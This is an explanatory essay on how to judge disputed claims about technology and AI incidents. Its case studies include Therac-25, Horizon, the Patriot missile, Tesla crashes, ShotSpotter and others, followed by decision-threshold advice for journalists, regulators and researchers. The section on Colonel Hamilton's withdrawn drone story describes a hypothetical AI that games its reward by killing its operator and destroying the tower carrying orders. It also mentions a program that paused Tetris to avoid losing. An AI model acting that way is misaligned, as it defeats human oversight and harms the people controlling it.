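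The 9% is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though people often repeat it as the Patriot's success rate. Patriots could have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof. The House committee had doubts even about the hits counted in the 9%, and some of those could be wrong.

The near-perfect rate was the official position for only a few months, but the auditors did not show how little strong evidence there was until about 20 months after Schwarzkopf's statement. The House committee thought that Schwarzkopf and Bush probably did not know their claims were false. It blamed the confusion of war, misleading computer signals and poor searches for damage. Another weakness of the Army's later assessments was that officials from the Patriot programme and staff from Raytheon, the missile's main contractor, carried them out.

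The true number of destroyed warheads is still disputed. Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 failures, while the Army's final figures allow for only 18 in all 44 engagements. Even if every Patriot that Lewis and Postol did not see on video succeeded, both counts can't be right. The Army had not released its scores for individual Scuds when Sullivan and colleagues wrote, so they could not tell which ones the two sides disagreed about. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), two of whom worked for Raytheon, replied that Postol's criteria almost guaranteed a verdict of failure. But Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, said in 1993 that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

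### What outsiders could reasonably have believed

When AECL sent its letter in February 1986, the Yakima staff could reasonably have thought an overdose unlikely. They had one strange injury, no machine records that pointed to a fault, and a false assurance that there were no other cases. But they had no good reason to think an overdose impossible, because they had eliminated the obvious alternatives and could not check AECL's reasoning. The easiest test would have been to call other hospitals that used the machine. The staff in Tyler had much more evidence in March. A patient had felt burning during treatment, the machine had displayed an error that nobody could explain, and engineers had ruled out an electric shock. An overdose was by then a serious possibility, and one day of tests that failed to reproduce the error was weak evidence against it.

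An outsider who heard about a single Horizon shortfall in 2000 could reasonably have suspected theft or a mistake at the till. But that suspicion did not justify a conviction if the only evidence of missing money came from the disputed system. After May 2009, outsiders had good reason to doubt every such conviction, though not to assume that every subpostmaster was innocent. By 2015, Roll's account contradicted the Post Office's denial on a factual point that Fujitsu's access records could help settle, so there was a strong case for having those records independently examined.

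In January 1991, outsiders could reasonably believe that Patriots were stopping many Scuds, because generals said so, the explosions looked convincing, and casualties were low. A perfect record was much less believable, since nobody had searched most of the places where warheads might have fallen, and low casualties could also mean that Scuds were inaccurate or had failed to explode. By the end of 1992, outsiders could be confident that the wartime claims were wrong and that the Army had not proved its 59% figure. They could also reasonably think the real rate was low, but had no sound basis for an exact number.

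## Cases in which the claim failed or the denial held

The institution was wrong in the disputes over the Therac-25, Horizon and the Patriot, but in other well-known disputes the accusation failed, in different ways. Evidence may refute a claim by showing that something else happened. The person who made the claim may withdraw it, which removes the main reason to believe it but may leave the facts unclear. Or the claim may remain unproven, as with the explanation that AI-driven patching caused the November 2026 outages. An unproven claim could still turn out to be true, though people often call all of these claims "debunked".

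### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack, so every refusal deprived the drone of points. "It killed the operator", Hamilton said. After the team trained it not to do that, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised his talk for the society.

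The story spread within days. Even in Hamilton's version, the operator existed only in the simulation and nobody was hurt, but headlines about a "killer" drone made that easy to miss.

On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's comments were probably "taken out of context" (Air Force Times, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). The society corrected its summary the same day. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that Hamilton said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

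The Air Force issued a blanket denial, and it would have struggled to offer anything better, since a test that never took place leaves no records. The "out of context" explanation fits the published words poorly, because Hamilton had said "We were training it in simulation". His own explanation fits them better. His retraction is not conclusive, because an officer might withdraw a true story if his employer had just denied it. But Hamilton was the only source. He gave no date, programme or contractor in the published summary, and no one who took part in such a test appears to have come forward publicly.

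A listener could also have asked about a technical gap in the story. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn points. It could learn to attack its operator only if the simulation let it attack the operator and if killing the operator stopped the refusals. Programmers would have had to build in both features, then do the same for the tower. A team studying this kind of failure might do so, but it would be odd in an ordinary targeting test.

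The experts interviewed in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* had doubted Hamilton's story from the start, and they disagreed with him to some extent about the risk. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, did not think the incident could have happened as described. Hamilton's withdrawal settled whether the Air Force had run the test, but not whether a badly designed drone might behave this way. Programs do find unwelcome ways to score points. Paul Scharre, a military AI expert interviewed for the article, gave the example of one that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

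### The empty driver's seat in Spring, Texas

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S hit a tree in Spring, a suburb of Houston, and caught fire. Its owner, William Varner, and his passenger, Everette Talbot, both died. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Constable Mark Herman said investigators were "100% sure" nobody had been driving, according to ABC13 (2021).

Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) shows that police were confident no one was driving largely because of the position of the bodies. Herman also cited witnesses who said the men had left to show how the car could drive itself (Claims Journal's *Texas Police to Demand Tesla Crash Data as Musk Denies Autopilot Use* (2021)).

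Two days after the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on Twitter that the data logs recovered so far showed that Autopilot was not on, and that the owner had not bought the more advanced Full Self-Driving package. He also wrote that standard Autopilot needs lane lines, which the street did not have. Herman said this was the first officials had heard from the company. Anyone could check the street for lane lines, but police could not yet test what Musk said about the logs.

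NTSB investigators took a similar car to the street and found that Autosteer, a necessary part of Autopilot, was not available there. They also obtained video from Varner's home security camera, which showed him getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) published both findings on 10 May, 23 days after the crash. The car had travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that would take about 12 seconds, which is very little time for a driver to climb into the back.

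The final report, NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, came out in February 2023. The car's crash recorder showed that the driver's seat belt was fastened and that someone had been using the accelerator (Krisher, 2023, *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*). The car had reached 67 miles per hour, while its cruise control could not have exceeded about 30 on that road. Varner's blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit. The NTSB gave the probable cause as speeding and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. It concluded that Varner had probably moved to the back seat after the crash.

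The police correctly reported where the bodies were but wrongly concluded that nobody had been driving. An empty driver's seat is strong evidence for that conclusion only if a driver could not have left the seat before the bodies were found. The witness statements were even weaker evidence, because they were about what the men planned to do.

Tesla's logs alone could not have settled the dispute. The fire destroyed the car's main data storage, so the NTSB could check Autopilot use only up to the last data the car had transmitted. The test on the street covered the missing seconds, and Bloomberg's *Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas Linked to Alcohol, Speeding, US Finds* (2023) quotes the board as saying it "confirmed the manufacturer-provided information".

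The finding cleared Autopilot, but Shepardson and Jin report in *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use* that the NTSB could not determine whether the car's doors would have opened by hand after the power failed.

### The petition on sudden acceleration

In December 2019 Brian Sparks, an investment adviser, asked NHTSA to recall Tesla's Model S, X and 3. He eventually cited 232 complaints that cars had accelerated on their own, 203 of which involved crashes. The dispute was mainly about pedals and motor controls, not AI, but as in many AI disputes, people's memories conflicted with a company's data.

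Tesla had already answered one of the owners, whose Model 3 had hit the stone wall between her garage doors, in July 2019. The company wrote that its logs showed the accelerator going from about 0% to 88% in roughly a second. NHTSA later compared this account with the log data, the crash recorder and video from the car, and confirmed the sequence of events (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2021).

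Ronald Belt, who had analysed the recorder data from the same crash, argued for a rival theory that a faulty brake light switch had made the brake pedal act like an accelerator. The record he relied on was genuine, but Tesla's reporting software had mistakenly swapped the plus and minus signs on the acceleration figures, so the car seemed to slow down when it was speeding up. Belt could have noticed that the recorded speed was rising at the same time.

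NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and had vehicle data for 118. It found no sign of a vehicle fault that had caused acceleration or weakened the brakes. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes for which it had logs, someone had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90%, no one braked. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

Sparks also cited a complaint about a car that moved after the driver had parked it and got out, which seemed to rule out driver error. The car's log showed that the motors were off, and NHTSA thought the car had most likely slid down a snowy driveway.

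A log records the pedal sensor's signal, so a faulty sensor could register a press that never happened. NHTSA answered that each pedal has two independent sensors, and a separate processor cuts power to the motor if their signals look wrong. It also checked service records for 204 of the vehicles and found only two with faults in the relevant parts, neither of which had caused sudden acceleration. NHTSA still relied partly on design information from Tesla for its answer.

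The 118 crashes are a large enough sample to say something about the rest. If a defect had caused even 5% of the crashes, the chance that none of the 118 would show it is:

*0.95 × 0.95 × … (118 times) = 0.95¹¹⁸ ≈ 0.002*

That is about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the crashes without data were similar to the others and that the data would have revealed a defect. NHTSA's evidence comes close to refuting the claim for the 118 crashes, but it only makes a defect unlikely for the other 99.

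NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021 but said it could act later if new information emerged. Sparks had bet that Tesla's share price would fall, which gave him a motive to exaggerate, but he told a reporter he considered the matter settled (Automotive Report's *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles*).

A 2023 petition asked NHTSA to reconsider, arguing that heavy electrical demands could cause the acceleration. Another argued that Tesla's controls make drivers more likely to confuse the pedals. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA rejected the second argument in March 2026, citing very few relevant incidents and data showing that the cars had responded as intended.

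### The 80% ransomware figure

*Ransomware* is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated April 2025, has the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of its authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. That September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a trade website, repeated the figure as fact and described it as based on "comprehensive, real-world data".

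No single institution was accused in MIT Sloan's study of AI-driven ransomware, so the denial came from people who investigate such attacks. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* (Pixel Envy) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that incident response firms keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Other specialists objected that the study did not make clear how it determined that AI was involved (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*). Critics also complained that it seemed to count an attack as AI-driven if the gang behind it was known to use AI for anything.

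An invented example shows how much that last choice could matter. Suppose ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks. Eight of the gangs use AI, but only to translate messages in five of their 100 attacks:

*counting by gang: 8 × 100 = 800 of 1,000 attacks, or 80%*

*counting by attack: 8 × 5 = 40 of 1,000 attacks, or 4%*

Even the 4% would include attacks that would have gone ahead in much the same way without AI.

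MIT Sloan removed the paper about seven months after its date and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The withdrawal leaves the 80% figure without support but did not produce a better one. Beaumont's evidence suggests the true share was far lower at the time, but his comments date from 2025 and are a poor guide to how criminals use AI now.

### Builder.ai's 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed start-up that promised to make building an app easy, went bankrupt in 2025. Soon afterwards, news sites reported that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. The claim seems to have spread from a post on X dated 31 May, according to MobyGeek's *Builder.ai Collapse Exposes Massive AI Fraud in Tech Industry*, which repeats the claim as fact.

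Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, spoke to several former Builder.ai engineers and concluded that the story about the company faking AI with 700 engineers was untrue (The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*). The company had built a program that generated code using Claude and other language models.

The former engineers had a reason to defend their work, but they also knew first-hand how the product worked, and the people who spread the story apparently did not. Customers could have tested the story by timing how quickly the product wrote code, since a language model can write hundreds of lines in a minute or two, faster than a person pretending to be one could type.

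The Pragmatic Engineer quotes one headline saying that Builder.ai "faked AI with 700 engineers" and another saying that it used them "for coding work it marketed as AI-powered". Orosz's evidence refutes the first claim, but the second could be partly true if engineers did much of the work on customers' apps and the company exaggerated how much was automated. His sources did not clear Builder.ai of misleading customers or investors in other ways.

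### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, remains unproven. It comes from the UN report submitted with the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel described an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, in which forces allied with the UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the main passage, in which the panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The panel counted the Kargu-2 and other munitions among these autonomous weapons, which it said were "programmed to attack targets" even with no data link to an operator.

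The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom. The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, but does not establish that any attack took place without a human choosing the target. For instance, an operator could select a truck on a screen, and the drone could then follow it after losing contact. The panel also did not report any deaths or injuries from the drone.

News coverage went further than the passage, though often with a "may". The New York Times headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), is fairly close to it. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* adds that this may have been the first such attack, which is not in the passage. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked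 soldiers, and only then adds "if confirmed".

Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treats the use of autonomous weapons as established. It quotes the panel's sentence but replaces the words "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" with an ellipsis, so a reader of the quotation would not know that the panel had left open the possibility of ordinary drones.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial seems to conflict with STM's own description, summarised by The Independent, of a drone that uses machine learning to "select and engage targets". Both could be accurate if the software picks out possible targets and a person must approve the attack. STM also has mixed motives, since autonomy may attract buyers but invites calls for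 a ban.

An expert could test part of the denial by examining the software in a Kargu-2 of the same version. To learn what happened near Tripoli, investigators would also need the drone's settings from that day, or an account from whoever launched it. Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 was there, but not how it chose its target. More than five years later, no such evidence has publicly surfaced, so it would be wrong to cite the case either as the first autonomous killing or as a debunked story.

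### Comparing the nine disputes

| Case | Direct witness | Primary record | Checkable denial | Independent test | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 (denial false) | Patients and an operator | Error message, little else | Partly | Hospital physicist reproduced the fault | About 10 months from first injury |
| Horizon (denial false) | Subpostmasters | Logs, held by the institutions | Only by insiders | Court examined the system | About 20 years |
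| Patriot (official claim false) | None who could see the warheads | Television video, few data recorders | Partly | Auditors reviewed the evidence | About 20 months; true rate still disputed |
| Simulated drone (withdrawn) | One apparent witness, who retracted | None | No | None | About 10 days |
| Spring crash (refuted) | None to the crash itself | Home video, crash recorder | Yes | NTSB tested a similar car on the street | 23 days for the main evidence, 22 months for the final report |
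| Tesla acceleration (largely refuted) | Drivers | Data for 118 of 217 crashes | Yes, for one owner | NHTSA compared logs, recorders and video | 13 months |
| Ransomware paper (withdrawn) | None cited | Incident data, unclear method | Partly, from critics | None | About seven months |
| Builder.ai (refuted by insiders) | Former engineers, who contradicted it | None published | Partly, from former staff | None | Weeks |
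| Kargu-2 (unproven) | None public | None public | Partly | None | Unresolved |

The wording of a denial is a poor guide to whether it is true. The Air Force's bare statement held up, while AECL sent the Yakima hospital two pages of technical reasons that were wrong. Knowing which institution issued the denial is not enough either. Tesla was right about Autopilot in Spring, Texas, but in the *Benavides* case it told a court that it had produced all its data when it had not.

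The presence of direct witnesses also does not separate true claims from false ones. The Therac-25 patients and the Tesla drivers were probably equally sincere, but a patient can feel a burn, while a driver who presses the wrong pedal usually believes it is the brake. Many similar complaints suggest a common cause, but that cause may be a common human error. Hundreds of subpostmasters who had never met reported shortfalls because Horizon had bugs, whereas hundreds of Tesla drivers reported surges mostly because they had pressed the wrong pedal.

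It helps more to ask whether the accuser saw the disputed step or inferred it. The police in Spring inferred from where two bodies were found that no one had been driving, and critics of the ransomware paper could not tell how it had identified the use of AI. An inference can still be right, as it was for the subpostmasters, who could not see Horizon's code. But an accusation that rests on inference needs a good reason to rule out other explanations.

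Asking for details is another useful way to judge a claim. In Tyler, the operator could repeat her keystrokes until the Therac-25 failed again, which strengthened the claim. Hamilton's story did not hold up once people asked about the test.

The clearest difference is whether someone outside the dispute examined a record that could have proved the institution wrong. NHTSA had the logs from Tesla's cars, while defendants in the Horizon cases rarely saw the error logs. This distinction is partly circular, since such examinations often end disputes, and it helps little on the first day. But it gives outsiders a reason to watch how an institution responds when a regulator or court asks for its records. Refusing access can let a false denial stand longer, though it doesn't prove fault.

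The claim was refuted or withdrawn in five of the nine cases, but that proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often such claims are false, because all nine cases were included for their fame. The drone story spread because it resembled a film, and Horizon became a scandal because so many people suffered.

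## Deciding what to publish, order or record before the facts are settled

The disputes over the Therac-25, Horizon and the Patriot took months or years to resolve, but people had to act long before then. Hospitals had to decide whether to keep using the Therac-25, and courts had to decide whether to convict people in the Horizon cases. Today a journalist, a regulator and a researcher might all think a claim about an AI system is 40% likely to be true and still be right to act on it differently, because their mistakes have different consequences.

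### The decision threshold

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the formula, which also works for incident claims.

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Acting on the claim is a mistake only if it is false, so the average cost of acting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of acting wrongly. Doing nothing is a mistake only if it is true, so the average cost of doing nothing is *p* times the cost of wrongly not acting. Acting is the better choice when:

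*p > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)*

Two examples with invented costs show how far the threshold can move. A regulator is considering a two-week suspension of a driverless taxi service after a disputed crash. A needless suspension would cost 1 unit, mostly in lost fares, while leaving a dangerous service running would cost 9, mostly in injuries:

*1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%*

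A newspaper is considering whether to state as fact that the taxi's software caused the crash. If that is false, the damage to the company, the readers and the newspaper comes to 19 units. If it is true and the newspaper holds back, the cost is only 1, because it can still report the claim as an allegation:

*19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 95%*

If the regulator and the newspaper both think the claim is 40% likely to be true, the regulator should suspend the service and the newspaper should not state the claim as fact. The regulator's average loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units if it suspends the service and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 units if it does nothing.

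Acting on a low threshold means often being wrong. If a regulator suspended many services on claims that were each just over 10% likely, about nine in ten of the suspensions would be unnecessary. That is tolerable only if the suspensions are short and do little harm. Switching off a hospital's triage software could leave patients worse off if the staff have nothing better to use. If a needless suspension of that software did 6 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for suspending it would rise to 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

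The formula also assumes that the probability and the consequences are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same outcome in both. People who judge incidents can make a similar mistake by treating a claim as more probable because the alleged harm is severe, when the formula already counts that severity among the consequences.

Sometimes it is better to find out more first. Pauker and Kassirer calculated a separate threshold for ordering a test before deciding on treatment. For a journalist, the equivalent of a test may be one more phone call before deciding whether to publish.

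### Asking for a reply

A vague request for comment, such as "How do you respond to claims that your software failed?", makes it easy for the company to deny everything. It is better to ask which version was running, whether it gave a warning, who saw the warning and when, and whether the company will release the log.

A fair deadline for a reply depends on what the other side has to look up. In 2021 the Guardian gave the actor Noel Clarke about 29 hours to answer allegations of sexual misconduct, then extended the deadline to three weekdays. Wiggin's *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Limited* (2025), an article by the newspaper's solicitors, reports that the judge found this not unreasonable. Clarke knew the facts and had known about the investigation for weeks, and the Guardian reasonably feared that he would pressure its sources. A company may need engineers to find and read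 its logs, so a 29-hour deadline would be harder to defend unless people were in danger.

A judge rejected the Mail on Sunday's public interest defence after it accused two critics of statins, which lower cholesterol, of spreading "deadly propaganda". *Harcombe and Kendrick vs Associated Newspapers* (Gill, 2024) explains that the journalist's emails to the critics did not disclose how severe the articles would be, and that he did not show their answers to the experts helping him. The judge called the process "hollow and superficial" and criticised the lack of any record from the time of why the journalist thought publication was in the public interest. The Guardian's editors, by contrast, had two substantial memos on that question, which helped them in court.

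Once the institution replies, the reporter should state who alleges what, what the institution denies, and what the denial leaves open. For example, a sentence on Minab could include the officials' claim of overreliance on AI and Palantir's denial, then add that neither side has shown whether Maven recommended the school. The headline needs the same care, since many people read nothing else.

### ShotSpotter's suit against Vice

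ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts American police to gunfire. Software classifies and locates each sound, and human reviewers check the result. In July 2021 Vice published *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI*. Its main example was the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago prosecutors had charged with murder. ShotSpotter's software had classified a sound as a firework, and an employee had reclassified it as a gunshot. Vice also wrote that another employee later moved the alert's location close to where a camera had recorded Williams's car.

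The claim about the coordinates was wrong. Associated Press' *Clarification*, which corrects the agency's own story on the case, explains that ShotSpotter's first alert and later report both placed the sound around the same intersection, and only the street address had changed. According to ShotSpotter, the coordinates fell inside a large park whose official address was about a mile away. The Associated Press' original report of a changed address was accurate but misleading without the map, though it included the company's explanation.

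ShotSpotter sued Vice for about $300 million in October 2021. A Delaware Superior Court judge dismissed the case without a trial the following June (*ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC*, 2022). Under American law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. ShotSpotter did not dispute that it was a public figure.

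The judge, Sheldon Rennie, found that a privilege for fair reports of court proceedings covered the headline. It protects accurate accounts of what people said in court, even if they were mistaken. One of ShotSpotter's engineers had testified that the company changed classifications on customers' instructions "all the time". An editor at Vice had also tweeted that police were asking ShotSpotter to "fabricate gunshots from thin air". Rennie treated the tweet as opinion because it linked to the article, so readers could judge for themselves. He also found insufficient evidence of recklessness, writing that "sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness".

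Vice's court victory is poor evidence that its story was right. Rennie wrote that the location "was in fact changed", although ShotSpotter had asked permission to tell the court about the Associated Press's clarification (ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022)). About a month after the ruling, Vice added a note conceding that the coordinates had not moved.

ShotSpotter (2022) announced that Vice had retracted its "core allegations", which overstates what Vice withdrew. Vice withdrew the claim about the coordinates and clarified a detail about deleted audio in another case. It kept its headline, its account of the reclassified sound, and the testimony about requests from police. Chicago settled Williams's lawsuit in March 2026, but SoundThinking (2026), as ShotSpotter's maker is now called, says it was not a party. The settlement therefore does not support the withdrawn claim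 about the coordinates.

Vice told the court that ShotSpotter had disputed its facts only after publication. Vice might have prevented the error by asking directly about the coordinates and requesting both full reports.

### The same dispute in England

English law makes the publisher prove more, as the government's *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) set out.

| | United States | England |
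|---|---|---|
| Truth | A public figure must prove the statement false | The publisher must prove it substantially true |
| Honest mistakes | A public figure loses unless the publisher knew of the error or was reckless | The publisher needs a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest |
| Repeating an accusation | Usually counts as making it, but a privilege covers fair reports of court proceedings | Usually counts as making it, with exceptions for privileged reports and neutral reporting |

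Adding "allegedly" is not enough to avoid liability in England, as Jaffa Law's *One-all at half-time in Mike Ashley v Times Newspapers Ltd* points out. But a publisher that reports both sides of a dispute neutrally can use the public interest defence even if it has not verified the accusation.

Some American states have a similar rule, which dates from a 1977 case. According to the Digital Media Law Project, it generally applies only when a "responsible, prominent" person or organisation accuses a public figure, so an anonymous engineer's accusation would probably not qualify.

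In an English court, Vice could not have proved that the coordinates had changed. It might still have won by showing that it had reported court documents fairly, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Because ShotSpotter is a company, it would have had to show that the article had caused, or was likely to cause, it serious financial loss.

Winning in England can also be expensive. In *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd* (2025), the High Court upheld the Guardian's truth and public interest defences after a six-week trial in which 26 witnesses gave evidence for the truth defence. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys puts the newspaper's costs at about £6 million, of which the court ordered Clarke to pay an initial £3 million. A small publisher might reasonably hold back a claim it is almost sure of because it could not afford to prove it in court.

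### Why corrections only partly work

Other outlets had repeated Vice's error before Vice corrected it. The Associated Press notified every publisher that had received its uncorrected story, according to ShotSpotter's *Associated Press Joins Growing List of Media Outlets*. The Daily Beast added an editor's note, but the article's web address still contains the original claim. The Week's *Police are apparently trawling gunshot-detecting artificial intelligence to support their narratives* has a dated note explaining what the editors removed. Vice put an undated note at the end of a long article, where many readers will never see it.

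Even readers who see a correction may keep using the false information. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and some later read that this was wrong. Researchers then ask them questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never read it, according to the summary in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022). Even people who remember the correction can continue to rely on the false cause (*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*).

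The evidence is mixed on whether withdrawn accusations keep affecting opinions of a person. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) suggests that they may only when they fit the other information about that person. Stories about AI incidents usually offer a cause for an event, as the warehouse story does, so the results showing a stronger lasting effect are probably the better guide. This is a good reason to give heavy weight to the harm of stating a false claim as fact, which the publisher can't fully undo later.

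*Vaccination against misinformation* reports that warning people in advance reduces the effect of misinformation. A journalist should therefore say in the first story that the cause is disputed, instead of relying on a later correction. If a correction is needed, the journalist should put it at the top, date it, and explain what was wrong, what is right and which parts still stand. The headline, web address and any social media posts may also need changing.

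### What a regulator can order early

An order to preserve records puts little burden on a company, so it needs very little evidence. If losing the evidence would do 99 times as much harm as a needless order, the order is justified when the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after users had shared images of undressed women and children. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that this extended an order from the year before. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*.

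Demanding the records themselves is more burdensome, because staff have to find them and they may contain trade secrets and personal data. A regulator can start with the logs for the hour in question and ask for more if those logs conflict with the company's account.

A temporary limit needs even stronger evidence, though a narrow limit needs less than a broad one. A regulator might restrict one software version or require a person to approve each decision, and let the order expire on a fixed date unless there is a reason to renew it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after obtaining the full video of the accident, but a regulator facing a disputed claim may not have evidence that clear.

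The regulator should tell the accused company what the evidence against it is and let it respond before the order takes effect, or within days afterward if the danger is urgent. The regulator should say publicly that a temporary order is not a finding of fault. If the evidence later clears the company, the regulator should announce that as prominently as it announced the order.

### Contested cases in research

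A researcher can record a case as contested, but still has to decide whether to count it. Suppose a dataset holds 80 incidents in which AI's role is established, 20 of them fatal, and 40 in which it is contested, 28 of them fatal:

*without contested cases: 20 ÷ 80 = 25% fatal*

*with contested cases: 48 ÷ 120 = 40% fatal*

Leaving out the contested cases could make AI incidents seem less deadly than they are if companies fight hardest over deaths. Including them all could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, because some of the accusations will be false. The researcher should publish the figures with and without the contested cases. If they differ as much as these do, the data can't support a precise estimate.

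Another option is to weight each contested case by the probability that AI contributed. At 50% each, the 40 cases count as 20 and their 28 deaths as 14, so the fatal share is 34 ÷ 100, or 34%, though this figure is only as reliable as the 50% estimate.

Each coding decision needs a date and a reason so that someone else can revise it. A researcher who coded the Williams case in 2021 might have recorded that ShotSpotter moved the coordinates, and should have revised that entry in 2022. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of a commentary that calls Vice's reporting "seemingly accurate", so anyone who relied on that text alone would repeat the mistake. Researchers should save the version of the dataset they used and rerun the analysis when important cases change.

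### Whether to wait for official findings

People who want journalists to wait can point to the crash in Spring, Texas, where investigators took only 23 days to publish strong evidence against the police's claim that nobody had been driving. Early stories can also damage the evidence, because witnesses who read the same article are no longer independent. And if corrections only partly work, a company may never recover from a false accusation.

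But official findings may come very late or not at all. The Pentagon's report on Minab is still unpublished, and requiring everyone to wait for it would let the accused institution decide when anyone could discuss its conduct. Journalists can report an event while waiting to state its cause. In Spring, they could have reported the deaths and the positions of the bodies at once, and attributed the conclusion about the driver to the police.

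One reason to publish early is that publicity can uncover information. Computer Weekly's 2009 article on seven subpostmasters helped show people that they were not alone, years before a court examined Horizon. An early story can also warn people who are still using a dangerous system.

Publicity attracts mistaken complaints too. After a story about sudden acceleration, more drivers who pressed the wrong pedal may blame the car. Most of the benefit of publishing early comes from reporting what happened and what remains unknown, so it seldom justifies stating an unproven cause. If people may be in immediate danger, a newspaper can warn them about a possible fault without saying it has been proved.

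### A checklist for one incident

In an invented case, a night nurse tells a reporter that an AI camera in a care home failed to detect a resident's fall. The resident lay on the floor for six hours with a broken hip.

1. **Split the claim.** Hospital records confirm the injury, and a photograph shows the camera in the room. The reporter does not yet know whether the camera detected the fall or whether an alert would have brought help sooner.
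2. **Save the evidence.** On the first day, the family asks the home and the camera's maker to keep the video, the alert log and the software version. The regulator thinks the nurse's claim is 30% likely, which is more than enough for a preservation order.
3. **Look for other explanations.** Someone may have unplugged the camera, or staff may have ignored an alert.
4. **Ask for facts that a record could confirm.** The reporter asks the maker whether the camera was online, whether it sent an alert and to which phone, and allows three working days. The maker replies that the camera was offline all night.
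5. **Test the reply.** The home has its own reason to blame the maker, but it shares a network log that shows the camera was online. The reporter raises the probability of the nurse's claim to 60%.
6. **Choose each action by its own threshold.** The reporter attributes the claim to the nurse, because 60% is far below 95%. The headline is "Nurse says AI camera missed fall; maker disputes account". The regulator gives the maker a chance to respond, then orders hourly night checks for two weeks in homes that use the same version. It leaves the cameras on because they may still help. A researcher codes the injury as confirmed and the AI's role as contested.
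7. **Update every record.** Ten days later, the regulator obtains the alert log. The camera had detected the fall within a minute, but a software update had sent the alert to a disconnected phone. The nurse was wrong about the detection, and the maker was wrong about the connection. The newspaper changes its headline and puts a dated correction at the top. The regulator ends the night checks once the maker has repaired the alerts and the homes have tested them. The researcher records that the detection worked and the alert failed, then reruns the analysis.
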